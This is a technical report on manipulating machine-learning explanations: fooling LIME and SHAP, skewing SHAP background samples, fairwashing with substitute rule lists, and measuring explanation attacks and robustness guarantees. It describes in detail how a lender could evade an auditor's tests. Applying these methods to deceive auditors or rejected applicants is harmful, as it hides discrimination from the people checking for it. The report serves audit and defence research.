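In the LIME attack, the combined classifier agreed with the biased model f on every test case. In the SHAP attack on German Credit, it disagreed with f on about 20 of the 100 people in the test set. The combined classifier can depart from f only by using ψ, so it must have mistaken those people's real applications for artificial ones. It satisfies ε-agreement at ε = 0.2 but not at any stricter value, so it preserves the biased model's predictions only loosely.

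SHAP was also harder to fool when ψ used two harmless features. The attack then removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP shares must add up to a fixed total. When no single feature is the most informative, the total tends to spread over several, and race can still rank first.

Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the attacker has to know which of the two the auditor will run. Exact settings mattered less, since the SHAP attack that Slack and colleagues designed for a background of 10 representative records worked equally well with 5 or 15. Some later defences use artificial inputs that look more like real data, which would make it harder for the attacker to tell the two apart.

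The biased models that Slack and colleagues tested were extreme because each based its decisions on a single sensitive feature. An auditor who compared decisions by race on real COMPAS cases would see that race determined them, without using LIME or SHAP. A lender would be more likely to hide a model in which gender has a small effect alongside many other features. That might be easier because there is less bias to hide, but the experiments did not test such a model.

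### Choosing the data behind the explanation

As an earlier example showed, a lender can change the SHAP shares by choosing a convenient comparison group (the background). *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which a company does this. The auditor is harder to deceive than one who sees only explanations, because she starts with the model's scores for everyone in the dataset and knows who belongs to which group.

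Suppose the auditor finds that women's applications score lower on average than men's. The lender replies that the model doesn't use gender and that the gap comes from legitimate differences such as debt. To test this, she asks for data on which to run SHAP. For privacy reasons, they agree that the lender will hand over a random sample of each group instead of every record.

The auditor computes SHAP shares for each woman x against each man z and averages them. With φᵢ(x, z) for the share of feature i in one comparison, and D₀ and D₁ for the women and the men,

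Φᵢ = average of φᵢ(x, z), and ΣΦᵢ = average score in D₀ − average score in D₁

The shares therefore divide the whole gap between the features. A large negative share for gender would count against the lender.

The lender samples the women honestly but is more likely to select some men than others. If man j has weight ωⱼ, gender's share in a large sample approaches Σωⱼ Φ_gender(zⱼ), where Φ_gender(zⱼ) is its share when the women are compared with that man alone. The lender chooses weights that make this sum small without changing the distribution of the men's scores too much. It measures the change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

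Suppose the gap is −0.25. Gender accounts for −0.3 when the comparison is with one half of the men and −0.1 when it is with the other half, so a representative sample gives an average of −0.2. A sample with 10% from the first half and 90% from the second gives 0.1 × (−0.3) + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.12. If the lender picks men whose average score matches that of all men, the total gap stays at −0.25, and an auditor who does the arithmetic correctly will attribute −0.13 to the other features instead of −0.05.

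No weighting could bring gender's share closer to zero than −0.1 in this example, because that is the smallest effect in any comparison. In a purely additive model, like the three-feature loan score with a term for gender, gender would contribute the same amount in every comparison between a woman and a man, so the attack would achieve nothing. The attack works only if the effect of gender varies with the other features, as it probably does in most models that lenders would bother to explain with SHAP.

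Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on four datasets, with 200 records from each group. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's share by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank-marketing dataset, and by about 50% on census income data and Communities and Crime. Their auditor used two standard statistical tests to compare the scores in the samples with those in the full dataset, and consistently failed to detect the fraud.

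The fraud may still be detectable. The company in the scenario knows the auditor's tests, rehearses against them, and keeps only weights that usually pass. Those tests compare scores, so they could miss a skewed mix of ages or jobs among the selected men. If the auditor drew the record numbers at random herself, the company couldn't choose which records she saw, though this would help only if it couldn't alter them. The main version of the method hides only one sensitive feature, and it applies only to the common form of SHAP that ignores correlations between features.

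Baniecki and Biecek had earlier attacked SHAP's background data with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the records. According to Laberge and colleagues, this can generate unrealistic people because it ignores correlations between features, and nothing in its objective keeps the altered data close to the original. In their comparison, the auditor systematically detected the attack. They were testing a rival method, but their explanation is convincing because selecting real records avoids generating unrealistic people.

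A provider can also manipulate an explanation by changing how the data are represented. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who controls how raw data become model inputs, and an auditor who receives the processed data and can only query the model. The vendor looks for a transformation that lowers a protected feature's SHAP ranking while keeping the explanation's fidelity above a threshold. One such transformation replaces a continuous feature with ranges. If a model receives age only as "under 50" or "50 and over", a SHAP comparison between applicants aged 52 and 58 gives age a share of zero. Grouping is a normal part of preparing data, so the auditor can't infer bad intent from it. She would need the raw data to find out whether other ranges would have made age look important.

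*The Unseen Hand* (2026) introduces "shuffling" attacks that repeatedly make small, random changes. The attacker can tune how often these changes occur to reach a chosen level of apparent fairness while confusing SHAP. Like the untargeted attacks discussed earlier, confusing SHAP is a weaker result than making it return a chosen explanation. The claim that the attacks are stealthy also needs a named detector, for the same reason as in the audit above.

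### Explaining one model with another

The most direct way to control an explanation is to take it from a different model than the one making the decisions. In *Fairwashing*, which introduced the term, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that keeps using its unfair model for decisions but shows an auditor or a group of complainants a simple, fairer substitute. The company needs only the unfair model's predictions to build the substitute, so it could do this even with a model it had bought and couldn't inspect.

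Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Fidelity is 1 minus the share of disagreement. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. Raising β favours fairer lists over more faithful ones. The program returns many candidates, and the company picks the most convenient one.

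Aïvodji and colleagues selected lists that were at most half as unfair as the model they claimed to explain.

| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

On the Adult Income census data, a separate auditing tool ranked gender second among the features that influenced the model, but last among those that influenced the rules. The recidivism result is less impressive because the rules contradict the model for about one person in four, and each of these people could notice that the stated rules don't lead to the decision they received.

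Giving each person a separate explanation solves that problem for the company. For each complainant, LaundryML searches for a list that matches the model's outcome for that person and is fair among similar people. At the highest setting of β, it found a list with zero measured unfairness for each of the 2,634 women in the Adult Income test, all of whom had received an unfavourable prediction. For each of the 285 black defendants in the recidivism test, it found a list at most half as unfair as the model. Fidelity to a single decision is a very weak requirement, because the company can use a different list for the next person.

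High fidelity doesn't rule out fairwashing for a group either. Suppose a model's approval rates for two groups of equal size differ by 13 percentage points. An explanation's rules can close the gap by approving an additional 13% of the disadvantaged group. This changes the answer for only 6.5% of all people, so an explanation that shows no gap can still have 93.5% fidelity. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) propose measuring this risk by computing the range of unfairness among high-fidelity explanations. If the range is wide, the fairness of any one explanation reveals little about the model.

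In the 2019 experiments, fidelity fell slightly on people outside the group used to fit the rules, which might have offered a way to detect fairwashing. But in the 2021 paper, fairwashed explanations could also be used to justify later decisions about other people, and could carry over to other models, so Aïvodji and colleagues expect detection to be difficult in practice.

An auditor who has the model's actual decisions for both groups can measure the gap between them without looking at the rules. A substitute can deceive her only about the cause of the gap, which is also what the company in the SHAP audit disputes. Rejected applicants don't have those decisions, so a substitute can hide the gap itself from them.

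### What an outsider can check

A rejected loan applicant usually has only one decision and one letter explaining it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare her to someone turned away from a nightclub, where the bouncer may blame the person's shoes because he can't admit the real reason. They prove that a single explanation from a remote service can't reveal such a lie. For example, if the applicant has debt of 0.5, the lender can always claim to reject anyone with debt above 0.45, which is consistent with everything she knows.

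If she meets someone with debt of 0.6 whom the lender approved, that approval disproves the claim. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors or groups of users who pool decisions and explanations in this way and look for contradictions. In their analysis, success can require an impractically large number of queries, particularly when there are many features. A key factor is locality, or how small a neighbourhood each explanation covers.

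If an explanation applies only to people within a tenth of each feature's scale, and applicants are spread evenly, it covers one applicant in 1,000 when there are three features. With 10 features, it covers one in 10 billion, and an auditor will probably never find a second case to test it against. Real applicants cluster, so the true numbers would be less extreme. Still, a lender that says "debt was decisive in your case" is making a claim that almost nobody can contradict. A provider that wanted people to be able to check its explanations would have to state which other applicants each one covers.

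*XAudit* (2022) found that honest explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed in its experiments, although the benefit in theory varied greatly with the type of explanation. The paper leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future work, so an audit plan that relies on this reduction assumes that the lender's explanations are honest.

Cryptography can remove some of the provider's freedom. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model, and then attaches to each letter a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation came from the committed model by a stated procedure. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for LIME. If the proof also covers the decision, the lender can't secretly use one model for decisions and another for explanations.

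Such a proof concerns how the lender computed the explanation, and several of the attacks above involve no false computation.

| Attack | Would the proof expose it? |
|---|---|
| Fair-looking substitute | Yes, because the explanation comes from a different model |
| Skewed background for SHAP | Only if the proof also covers how the lender drew the sample |
| Model that treats artificial inputs differently | No, because LIME really does return that explanation for the committed model |
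| Fine-tuned network | No, for the same reason |

To find the last two, an auditor has to test the committed model's behaviour. She could submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in gender, or alter the pixels that a heat map ranks highest. The proof also doesn't solve the problem that Bordt and colleagues raise about settings, because a lender can choose the settings that suit it best and then honestly prove that it used them.

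### Legal duties to explain

Providers often explain their decisions because the law requires it, and when the requirement is vague, they can choose an explanation that suits them. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues argued that European rules left this loophole because they did not specify what made an explanation valid. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since narrowed the loophole in Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a contract to an Austrian customer after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

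The court interpreted the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. A person subject to such a decision can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and a complex formula is not enough. In this report's terms, "actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful. A letter based on a fair-looking substitute for the model would seem to fail that requirement, even if the substitute predicted the decision correctly.

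The ruling doesn't give the customer a way to verify what she is told. But if a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The authority or court could have far better access than the customer, possibly including access to the model. Whether it could detect a fine-tuned model or a skewed SHAP sample would still depend on what it asked for and which tests it ran.

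Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. They can ask whoever uses the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method, so the provider still has the choice of method that Bordt and colleagues warn about.

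It is now less clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For the listed uses, including credit scoring, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on a system's high-risk status, a rejected applicant may be unable to rely on it before then. In the meantime, the GDPR right is the safer basis for a request, though it covers only decisions that count as automated under that law.

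## Measuring whether an explanation attack has succeeded

A researcher who claims to have changed an explanation has to show how much it changed, and the result can depend more on the measure than on the attack. Suppose an image is a single row of ten pixels and a dog covers pixels 4 to 9. An explanation method scores each pixel before and after an attack, and the model labels the image "dog" both times.

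| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Score after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The top three pixels were 4, 5 and 6 before the attack and 7, 8 and 9 after it. Two identical explanations score 1 on each of the measures below.

| Measure | How it works | Value here | What it ignores |
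|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap, k = 3 | The share of the k highest-scoring pixels that appear in both sets | 0 | The order within each set, all other pixels, and how far apart the two sets are |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in a pixel's rank and n is the number of pixels | 0.62 | The size of the scores, and whether the pixels that changed rank were important |
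| Kendall's rank correlation | (pairs of pixels in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs | 0.47 | The same things as Spearman's |
| Cosine similarity | Σgᵢg̃ᵢ / (‖g‖ ‖g̃‖) | 0.92 | The overall size of the scores, and the distance between pixels |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | The formula given earlier for images, applied to the two heat maps | 0.62 | Whether a window contains anything important, since two blank windows score 1 |

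(The SSIM value treats the whole row as one window and leaves out the small constants.)

An attacker could report the overlap and claim complete success, while a defender could report the cosine similarity and claim that the explanation barely changed. The cosine similarity is high partly because every score is positive, so even reversing the whole ranking would leave it at 0.57.

The overlap depends heavily on k. It is 0 for the top three pixels, 50% for the top four and 100% for the top six. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports the overlap at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features, which makes it harder to pick a convenient k. Papers can also use the same name for different measures. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's measure as the share of pairs in the same order, without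 subtracting the share in the opposite order. That version gives 0.73 here, and two unrelated rankings would average 0.5 instead of 0.

None of the five measures uses the position of the dog. If the dog covered only pixels 4 to 6 and the rest were grass, all the values would be the same, but a reader would see that the heat map had moved off the dog. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the centre of the heat map moved, and found that this matched the change people perceive more closely than overlap or rank correlation did. In the example, the centre moves by just over half a pixel. But the centre can stay exactly where it was if the map splits into two halves that move in opposite directions.

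### Giving credit for near misses

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual measures penalise small shifts too heavily and so make explanations look more fragile than they are. Their locality-sensitive measures, called LENS, count a top pixel as preserved if it lies within w pixels of a top pixel in the other map. With S for the old top k, T for the new top k and N_w for a set together with its neighbours up to w pixels away, the two versions are

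|S ∩ N_w(T)| / k and |N_w(S) ∩ T| / k

For the row of ten pixels, both versions give 1/3 at w = 1, 2/3 at w = 2 and 1 at w = 3, so the same attack that counted as a total success now counts as a total failure.

Allowing a one-pixel tolerance also makes a large difference to the measured success of published attacks. Kamath and colleagues repeated the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on integrated gradients, using two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). By the ordinary count, about 40% of the top 100 pixels remained in the top 100 after the attack, but the figure rose to over 90% with the tolerance.

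Part of that rise occurs because the measure is easier to satisfy. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels. If two maps each placed their top 100 pixels at random, about 13% of one map's top pixels would coincide with the other's, but around 70% would be within one pixel of one. Real heat maps form clusters, so their chance level would differ, but a score of 90% should be reported with an estimate of that level.

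Kamath and colleagues also suggest choosing top pixels that are spread out, so that they can't all come from one small region. On one photograph of a flower, the ordinary overlap after the attack was 0.14. With spread-out pixels, the overlap was 0.87 at a tolerance of one pixel (w = 1) and 0.95 at two. The 0.87 is more informative because the neighbourhoods of 1,000 pixels can cover at most 9,000 of the image's 16,384 pixels at w = 1, whereas they could cover the whole image at w = 2. Spreading out the pixels also changes the explanation, so the result doesn't apply to someone who sees the original heat map.

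Kamath and colleagues conclude that attributions appear fragile because the measures used to compare them are fragile. Their ImageNet results are more mixed. After random noise, allowing a tolerance of three pixels raised the overlap from 26% to 71% for integrated gradients, but only from 10% to 25% for layer-wise relevance propagation. They also report a survey in which 70% of answers favoured the locality-sensitive measure, although that category included people who noticed that the two maps differed.

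Rewriting the attack to target the one-pixel measure directly made it weaker even by that measure. This shows that the obvious search fails, but a better one might succeed. The approach also needs features with a meaningful distance between them. On a loan form, income isn't "near" debt, so an explanation that moves from one to the other has simply changed.

### A changed explanation can be a correct one

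So far, a large difference between the explanations before and after the attack has counted as damage. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that the model may have reached its answer differently on the altered input, in which case a faithful explanation should change.

Their argument starts from the fact that a prediction-preserving attack usually holds only the label fixed. The label reduces a long calculation to one of a few answers. Even a model that chose between two classes uniformly at random would give the original and altered inputs the same label half the time. Ordinary adversarial examples show that a network can perform very different calculations on inputs that look alike to people. An attacker who searches for an image with the same label but a different explanation may therefore find one for which the model's calculation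 has changed and the explanation method has correctly reported the change.

Ghorbani and colleagues accept much of this. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and they write that it does so correctly both before and after the attack. They attribute the difference between the maps to the network's fragility, and Baniecki and Biecek repeat this diagnosis in their survey. The ripple function from the section on input attacks is a clear example, because its gradient is correct at both points.

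The objection undermines the claim that an attack has broken an explanation method, but not the claim that an attacker can control what a recipient reads. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an indistinguishable scan with the same diagnosis would have produced a map highlighting a different spot, the doctor's map is a poor guide even if it is faithful. It describes the network's response to one exact set of pixel values, but the doctor wants to know about the patient, whose next scan will have slightly different values.

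If an attack changes an explanation but the new explanation still accurately reflects the model, whether the attack has succeeded seems to depend on the threat model. It can count as a success if the threat model is concerned with harm to the recipient, but not if the threat model blames the explanation method. In the latter case, the remedy may be to train a smoother network.

Explanations also shouldn't always be required to be stable. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no feature attribution can both point people towards a better decision and change continuously with the input. Suppose a lender approves loans below €2,000 and above €10,000 but rejects everything in between, and applicants can change the amount by up to €5,000. Someone asking for €4,000 needs a negative score, meaning "ask for less", and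 someone asking for €8,000 needs a positive one. A score that changes continuously must pass through zero somewhere between them, and an applicant at that point gets no advice although a better decision is within reach. To advise every rejected applicant, the score must jump from negative to positive.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, respond to the objection by changing which inputs they compare. They cite an earlier version of the work by Kamath and colleagues and agree that existing measures react too strongly to random changes. But they keep a plain distance between explanations, and count two inputs as similar only if the model also responds to them similarly:

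|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

F_y is the logit for the predicted class, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. They train a generator to produce such inputs, then average the distance ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂ over them.

Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure on an accurate and an inaccurate version of each of three image networks. It ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both versions, while an older sensitivity measure gave different rankings. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the older measure placed integrated gradients last for the network with 83.9% accuracy but fourth for the one with 56.9%. Kiourti and colleagues take their measure's consistency as evidence that it separates the explanation method's weaknesses from the network's.

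That conclusion is too strong. The example images use δ = 5, and if the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit cuts its odds by a factor of about 148. A much smaller δ wouldn't justify the conclusion either, because even inputs with exactly the same score can have very different gradients, as in the ripple function. The measure also averages over similar inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. It is better suited to comparing explanation methods in ordinary use than to judging an attack.

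### Noise of equal size

Researchers should measure how much an explanation would have changed anyway before they attribute a change to an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with random noise of the same size as the attack, and the noise alone displaced most of the top-ranked pixels. Kamath and colleagues report figures for noise on other datasets, also using integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Overlap after separate noise for each image | Overlap after one noise pattern for all images |
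|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75% | 59% |
| Fashion MNIST | 54% | 53% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 82% | 93% |
| Flower | 82% | 93% |

The attack on Fashion MNIST left about 40% of the top pixels in place, a loss of about 60 percentage points, but noise accounts for 46 of those points. On MNIST, noise accounts for 25 points. Kamath and colleagues write that random noise can be as strong as the established attacks under existing measures. That is close to true for Fashion MNIST but not for the flower images, where the attack left far fewer of the top pixels in place than noise did.

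A fair noise test has to meet the same conditions as the attack. The noisy copies should keep their label, but they may not. In a demonstration by Kiourti and colleagues, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the label of about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. The test should also get as many attempts as the attack. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues takes 300 steps and keeps the most damaging image it finds. Comparing that image with the most damaging of 300 random images would show how much the attacker gains from knowing the model rather than from trying many times.

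Noise can also provide a threshold for success. An experimenter could count an attack as successful on an image only if it meets its condition on the label and changes the explanation more than, say, 95 of 100 noisy copies of the image do. The experimenter could then report the share of images on which the attack met both conditions, which can't be determined from an average distance.

An attack that alters the model needs a different baseline, which is how much explanations vary between models trained without manipulation. Two such models can have nearly equal accuracy but different explanations, a form of the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares top-k overlap between pairs of these models at several limits on how much their performance may differ. If the explanations from a lender's altered model and its original differ no more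 than those from two unmanipulated models, the difference alone is not evidence of manipulation.

### Testing faithfulness before and after

Noise shows whether the attack caused the change, but not whether the new explanation is false. For that, the experimenter can adapt the pixel test of Heo and colleagues and delete each map's top-ranked pixels to see how far the probability of the label falls. For an attack on the input, both maps need testing on both images. With invented numbers for the dog, the results might look like this:

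| Fall in the probability of "dog" | Delete pixels 4 to 6 | Delete pixels 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Altered image, if the explanation followed the model | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Altered image, if the explanation is now false | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the model has started relying on the other half of the dog and the new map is right. In the third, the model works as before and the new map is wrong.

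The result can depend on how the experimenter removes parts of the input. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One method scores a word by deleting it, another by replacing it with likely alternatives, and the third by blanking out the words around it. Each method scored best when the test modified the text in the way most like its own. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) likewise concludes that the best set of quality measures depends on the dataset and the model.

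These problems are less serious when comparing explanations before and after an attack than when comparing explanation methods, because the method and the deletion rule stay the same. But deleting pixels from an altered image also deletes part of the attacker's change. The probability may fall or rise because the attack has stopped working, and the test can't separate this effect from that of losing the pixels themselves. Repeating the test with several kinds of deletion, and with randomly chosen pixels for comparison, would at least show whether the result depends on one choice.

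Faithfulness needs testing even when an attack hasn't changed the explanation. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would give the same explanation under every attack, but it would reveal nothing about the model. Kiourti and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in SmoothGrad, which ranked second for robustness but last for fidelity. They measured fidelity as the correlation between the scores of random groups of features and the effect of removing those groups.

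### Random models and shifted inputs

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to detect explanations that barely depend on the model. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer or all at once, and compared the heat maps from before and after. An explanation of the loan model, for instance, should change if the weights 2, −3 and 1 are replaced with random numbers. In the data test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had no real pattern to learn, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

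*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that some methods produced maps that didn't depend on the model's parameters or training data. One was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects. Edges hardly move when an attacker changes each pixel slightly, so a method of this kind could pass a robustness test even though its maps don't reflect what the model has learned.

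*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the parameter test depends on the images used. If a photograph contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that outline it. The study therefore used images built to contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient map both passed this modified test, so a failure in the original test may reflect the images rather than the method.

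The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to a new image network and compares the maps from the trained and randomised networks by rank correlation and by Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks. The maps look more alike by Pearson correlation. Reporting only one measure could therefore make the same method look more or less dependent on the model.

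Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input in a way that has no effect on the model's behaviour. They added a constant to the input data, and found that many methods then gave different and misleading attributions. Suppose the lender starts recording debt as debt + 1 and adds 3 to every score to compensate:

2 × income − 3 × (debt + 1) + tenure + 3

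Every applicant gets the same score as before. The gradient is still (2, −3, 1), and the rejected applicant's SHAP share for debt is still −0.3, because the average debt moves by the same amount as the applicant's debt. But methods that multiply the gradient by the input now give debt a score of −3 × 1.5 = −4.5, instead of −3 × 0.5 = −1.5.

The model's behaviour is the same by construction, so a change in its reasoning can't explain the new score. Kindermans and colleagues use the term "input invariance" for the requirement that explanations pass this test. A failure may be due to the method's reference point rather than the method itself. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero also gives −4.5 for the recoded debt, but the score returns to −1.5 if the lender moves the reference from 0 to 1 along with the data. The result therefore depends on both the method and its reference, and a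 threat model should record who can choose that reference.

### Building a case with a known answer

The images with two objects also have a known correct explanation, which evaluations of explanations usually lack. If a network's label depends on the shape and not on the digit, an accurate map should highlight the shape. If an attacker moves the highlight to the digit without changing the label, either the map is wrong or the network now responds to the digit. Replacing the digit in the altered image with a different one would show which, because the label will stay the same if it still doesn't depend on the digit.

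The experimenter has to check that the network learned the intended rule, because training it on the shape doesn't guarantee that it uses nothing else. Slack and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by building biased classifiers that used only race, so any explanation that ranked another feature first was wrong about the decisions people received.

Agreement with human annotations does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) evaluates explanations of a language model partly by how much the scores vary under random noise and partly by how well the top-scoring words match words that people marked as relevant. The noise test measures stability without an attacker. The comparison with human annotations measures plausibility, but a model can reach its answer without using the words a person would need. Ju and colleagues trained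 a network to answer questions about a passage, then deleted the questions, and the network kept its original answer in 64% of cases. For many of those answers, a faithful explanation would give the question little weight and would therefore count as wrong when compared with human annotations.

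## Stating what a defence guarantees

Researchers say many defences make explanations "robust" or "stable", but they use these words for different properties. Noppel and Wressnegger found one group using "attributional robustness" to mean that an explanation changes at most in proportion to the change in the input. Two other groups used it to mean that similar inputs with the same predicted class have similar explanations. A lender that bought a system with "robust" explanations couldn't tell from that word which property the system had. Only the first property limits how much the explanation can change when an applicant's changes to the form also change the decision.

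### Building a robustness notion

A robustness notion is a precise statement of how much an explanation may change, and over which pairs of inputs. Noppel and Wressnegger build each notion from restrictions, which select the pairs, and a constraint, which limits the change in the explanation. They use two restrictions:

- Nearby inputs: d(x, x̃) ≤ δ
- Same predicted class: F(x) = F(x̃)

They combine these with one of three constraints:

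- Lipschitz: d(g(x), g(x̃)) ≤ K × d(x, x̃)
- Bounded difference: d(g(x), g(x̃)) ≤ ε
- Equality: g(x) = g(x̃)

In this section, δ limits the change in the input and ε limits the change in the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger also allow g(x̃) to be multiplied by a positive factor, so that (2, −3, 1) and (4, −6, 2) count as the same explanation. The formulas here omit that factor.

A notion can include both restrictions, either one or neither, which gives twelve combinations.

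| Pairs covered | Equality | Bounded difference | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Too strict | Too strict | Usable |
| Same class | Too strict | Usable only if ε is large | Usable |
| Nearby | Usable around a single input | Usable | Usable |
| Nearby and same class | Usable around a single input | Usable | Usable |

Noppel and Wressnegger call three of these guarantees too strict. Requiring equal explanations for all pairs of inputs gives everyone the same explanation, and allowing a small bounded difference gives everyone nearly the same one. Requiring equality within a class allows only one explanation per class. They don't rule out a bounded difference within a class, but it is almost as restrictive, because a person rejected for high debt and a person rejected for low income would have to receive explanations that differ by no more than ε.

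The linear loan model's gradient meets the strictest notion because it is the same for every applicant, but applicants therefore learn nothing about their own applications from it. The SHAP shares vary between applicants. A change in debt changes debt's share by three times as much, and the other features have smaller multipliers, so the shares are Lipschitz with K = 3 if both distances use the L2 norm.

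Adding a restriction weakens a notion, because it then covers fewer pairs of inputs. Equality implies both of the other constraints. Some restricted notions are still equivalent to stronger ones. If every two inputs within δ of each other have equal explanations and the input space has no gaps, then all inputs have the same explanation, because a chain of short steps connects any two of them. Similarly, a Lipschitz constraint on nearby pairs extends to all pairs if the space is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A bounded difference does not extend in this way, because each step can add another ε.

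The chain can also break if every step has to stay in the same class. The lender in an earlier example approves loans below €2,000 and above €10,000. Both groups are in the class "approved", but any series of small changes from one to the other has to pass through rejected amounts.

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish a guarantee for all pairs of inputs from a guarantee around one input, which covers only pairs that include it. A defence can guarantee identical explanations around one input. For example, a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear piece, and Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola calculate how far an input can move in any direction without leaving its piece. Within that distance, a gradient map can't change, although other explanations of the same network might.

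### From a rate of change to a maximum change

A Lipschitz constraint limits the rate at which the explanation changes, but a recipient usually cares about the total change an attacker can cause. Suppose an explanation is Lipschitz with constant K for all inputs within δ of x. For any such input x̃,

d(g(x), g(x̃)) ≤ K × d(x, x̃) ≤ K × δ

The left-hand inequality is the Lipschitz constraint, and the right-hand one holds because x̃ is within δ of x. With K = 4 and δ = 0.05, the explanation changes by at most 0.2. The developer can therefore promise any ε of 0.2 or more. The constraint doesn't guarantee an ε of 0.1, because an explanation that changes at the maximum rate changes by 0.2 at the edge of the region.

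Noppel and Wressnegger's printed lemma has this condition backwards, as ε ≤ Kδ. Their proof and hierarchy diagram have the correct version, ε ≥ Kδ. A developer who copied the printed lemma could claim an ε as small as they liked.

A bounded difference doesn't imply a useful Lipschitz constant. In the ripple model from the section on input attacks, the gradient for x₂ always lies between −10 and 10, so it can never change by more than 20, but its Lipschitz constant K is 10,000. The Lipschitz bound is almost exact at δ = 0.0001, where it is 1, but at δ = 0.05 it is 500, far more than the gradient can change. A developer should therefore state both K and the maximum change at the distance the attacker can reach.

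### One defence against several attackers

The loan applicant who lowered the debt figure from 0.50 to 0.46 changed the SHAP shares by 0.12. This is three times the change in the debt figure, the most that the Lipschitz guarantee with K = 3 allows. The guarantee held, but the lender still approved a loan it should have rejected. If an officer had compared the reasons with those from an earlier application, the guarantee would have helped the applicant by keeping the two sets of reasons similar.

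Noppel and Wressnegger describe how defending against one attacker can help another. To stop a prediction-preserving attacker, a defender needs explanations that stay similar among nearby inputs of the same class. To stop a dual attacker, explanations must also stay similar when the class changes, which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. The defender could instead require the explanation to change by more than some threshold whenever the class changes, but this would help an untargeted dual attacker, who wants a different decision and any different explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far these requirements conflict.

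Part of the conflict disappears when the two requirements apply to different pairs of inputs. A defender can limit the change in the explanation to ε for nearby inputs of the same class and require a change of more than t for nearby inputs of different classes. The loan model can meet both requirements if it explains the decision instead of the score. The explanation would be (2, −3, 1) for every approval and (−2, 3, −1) for every rejection, so it would be constant within each class and differ by about 7.5 between classes.

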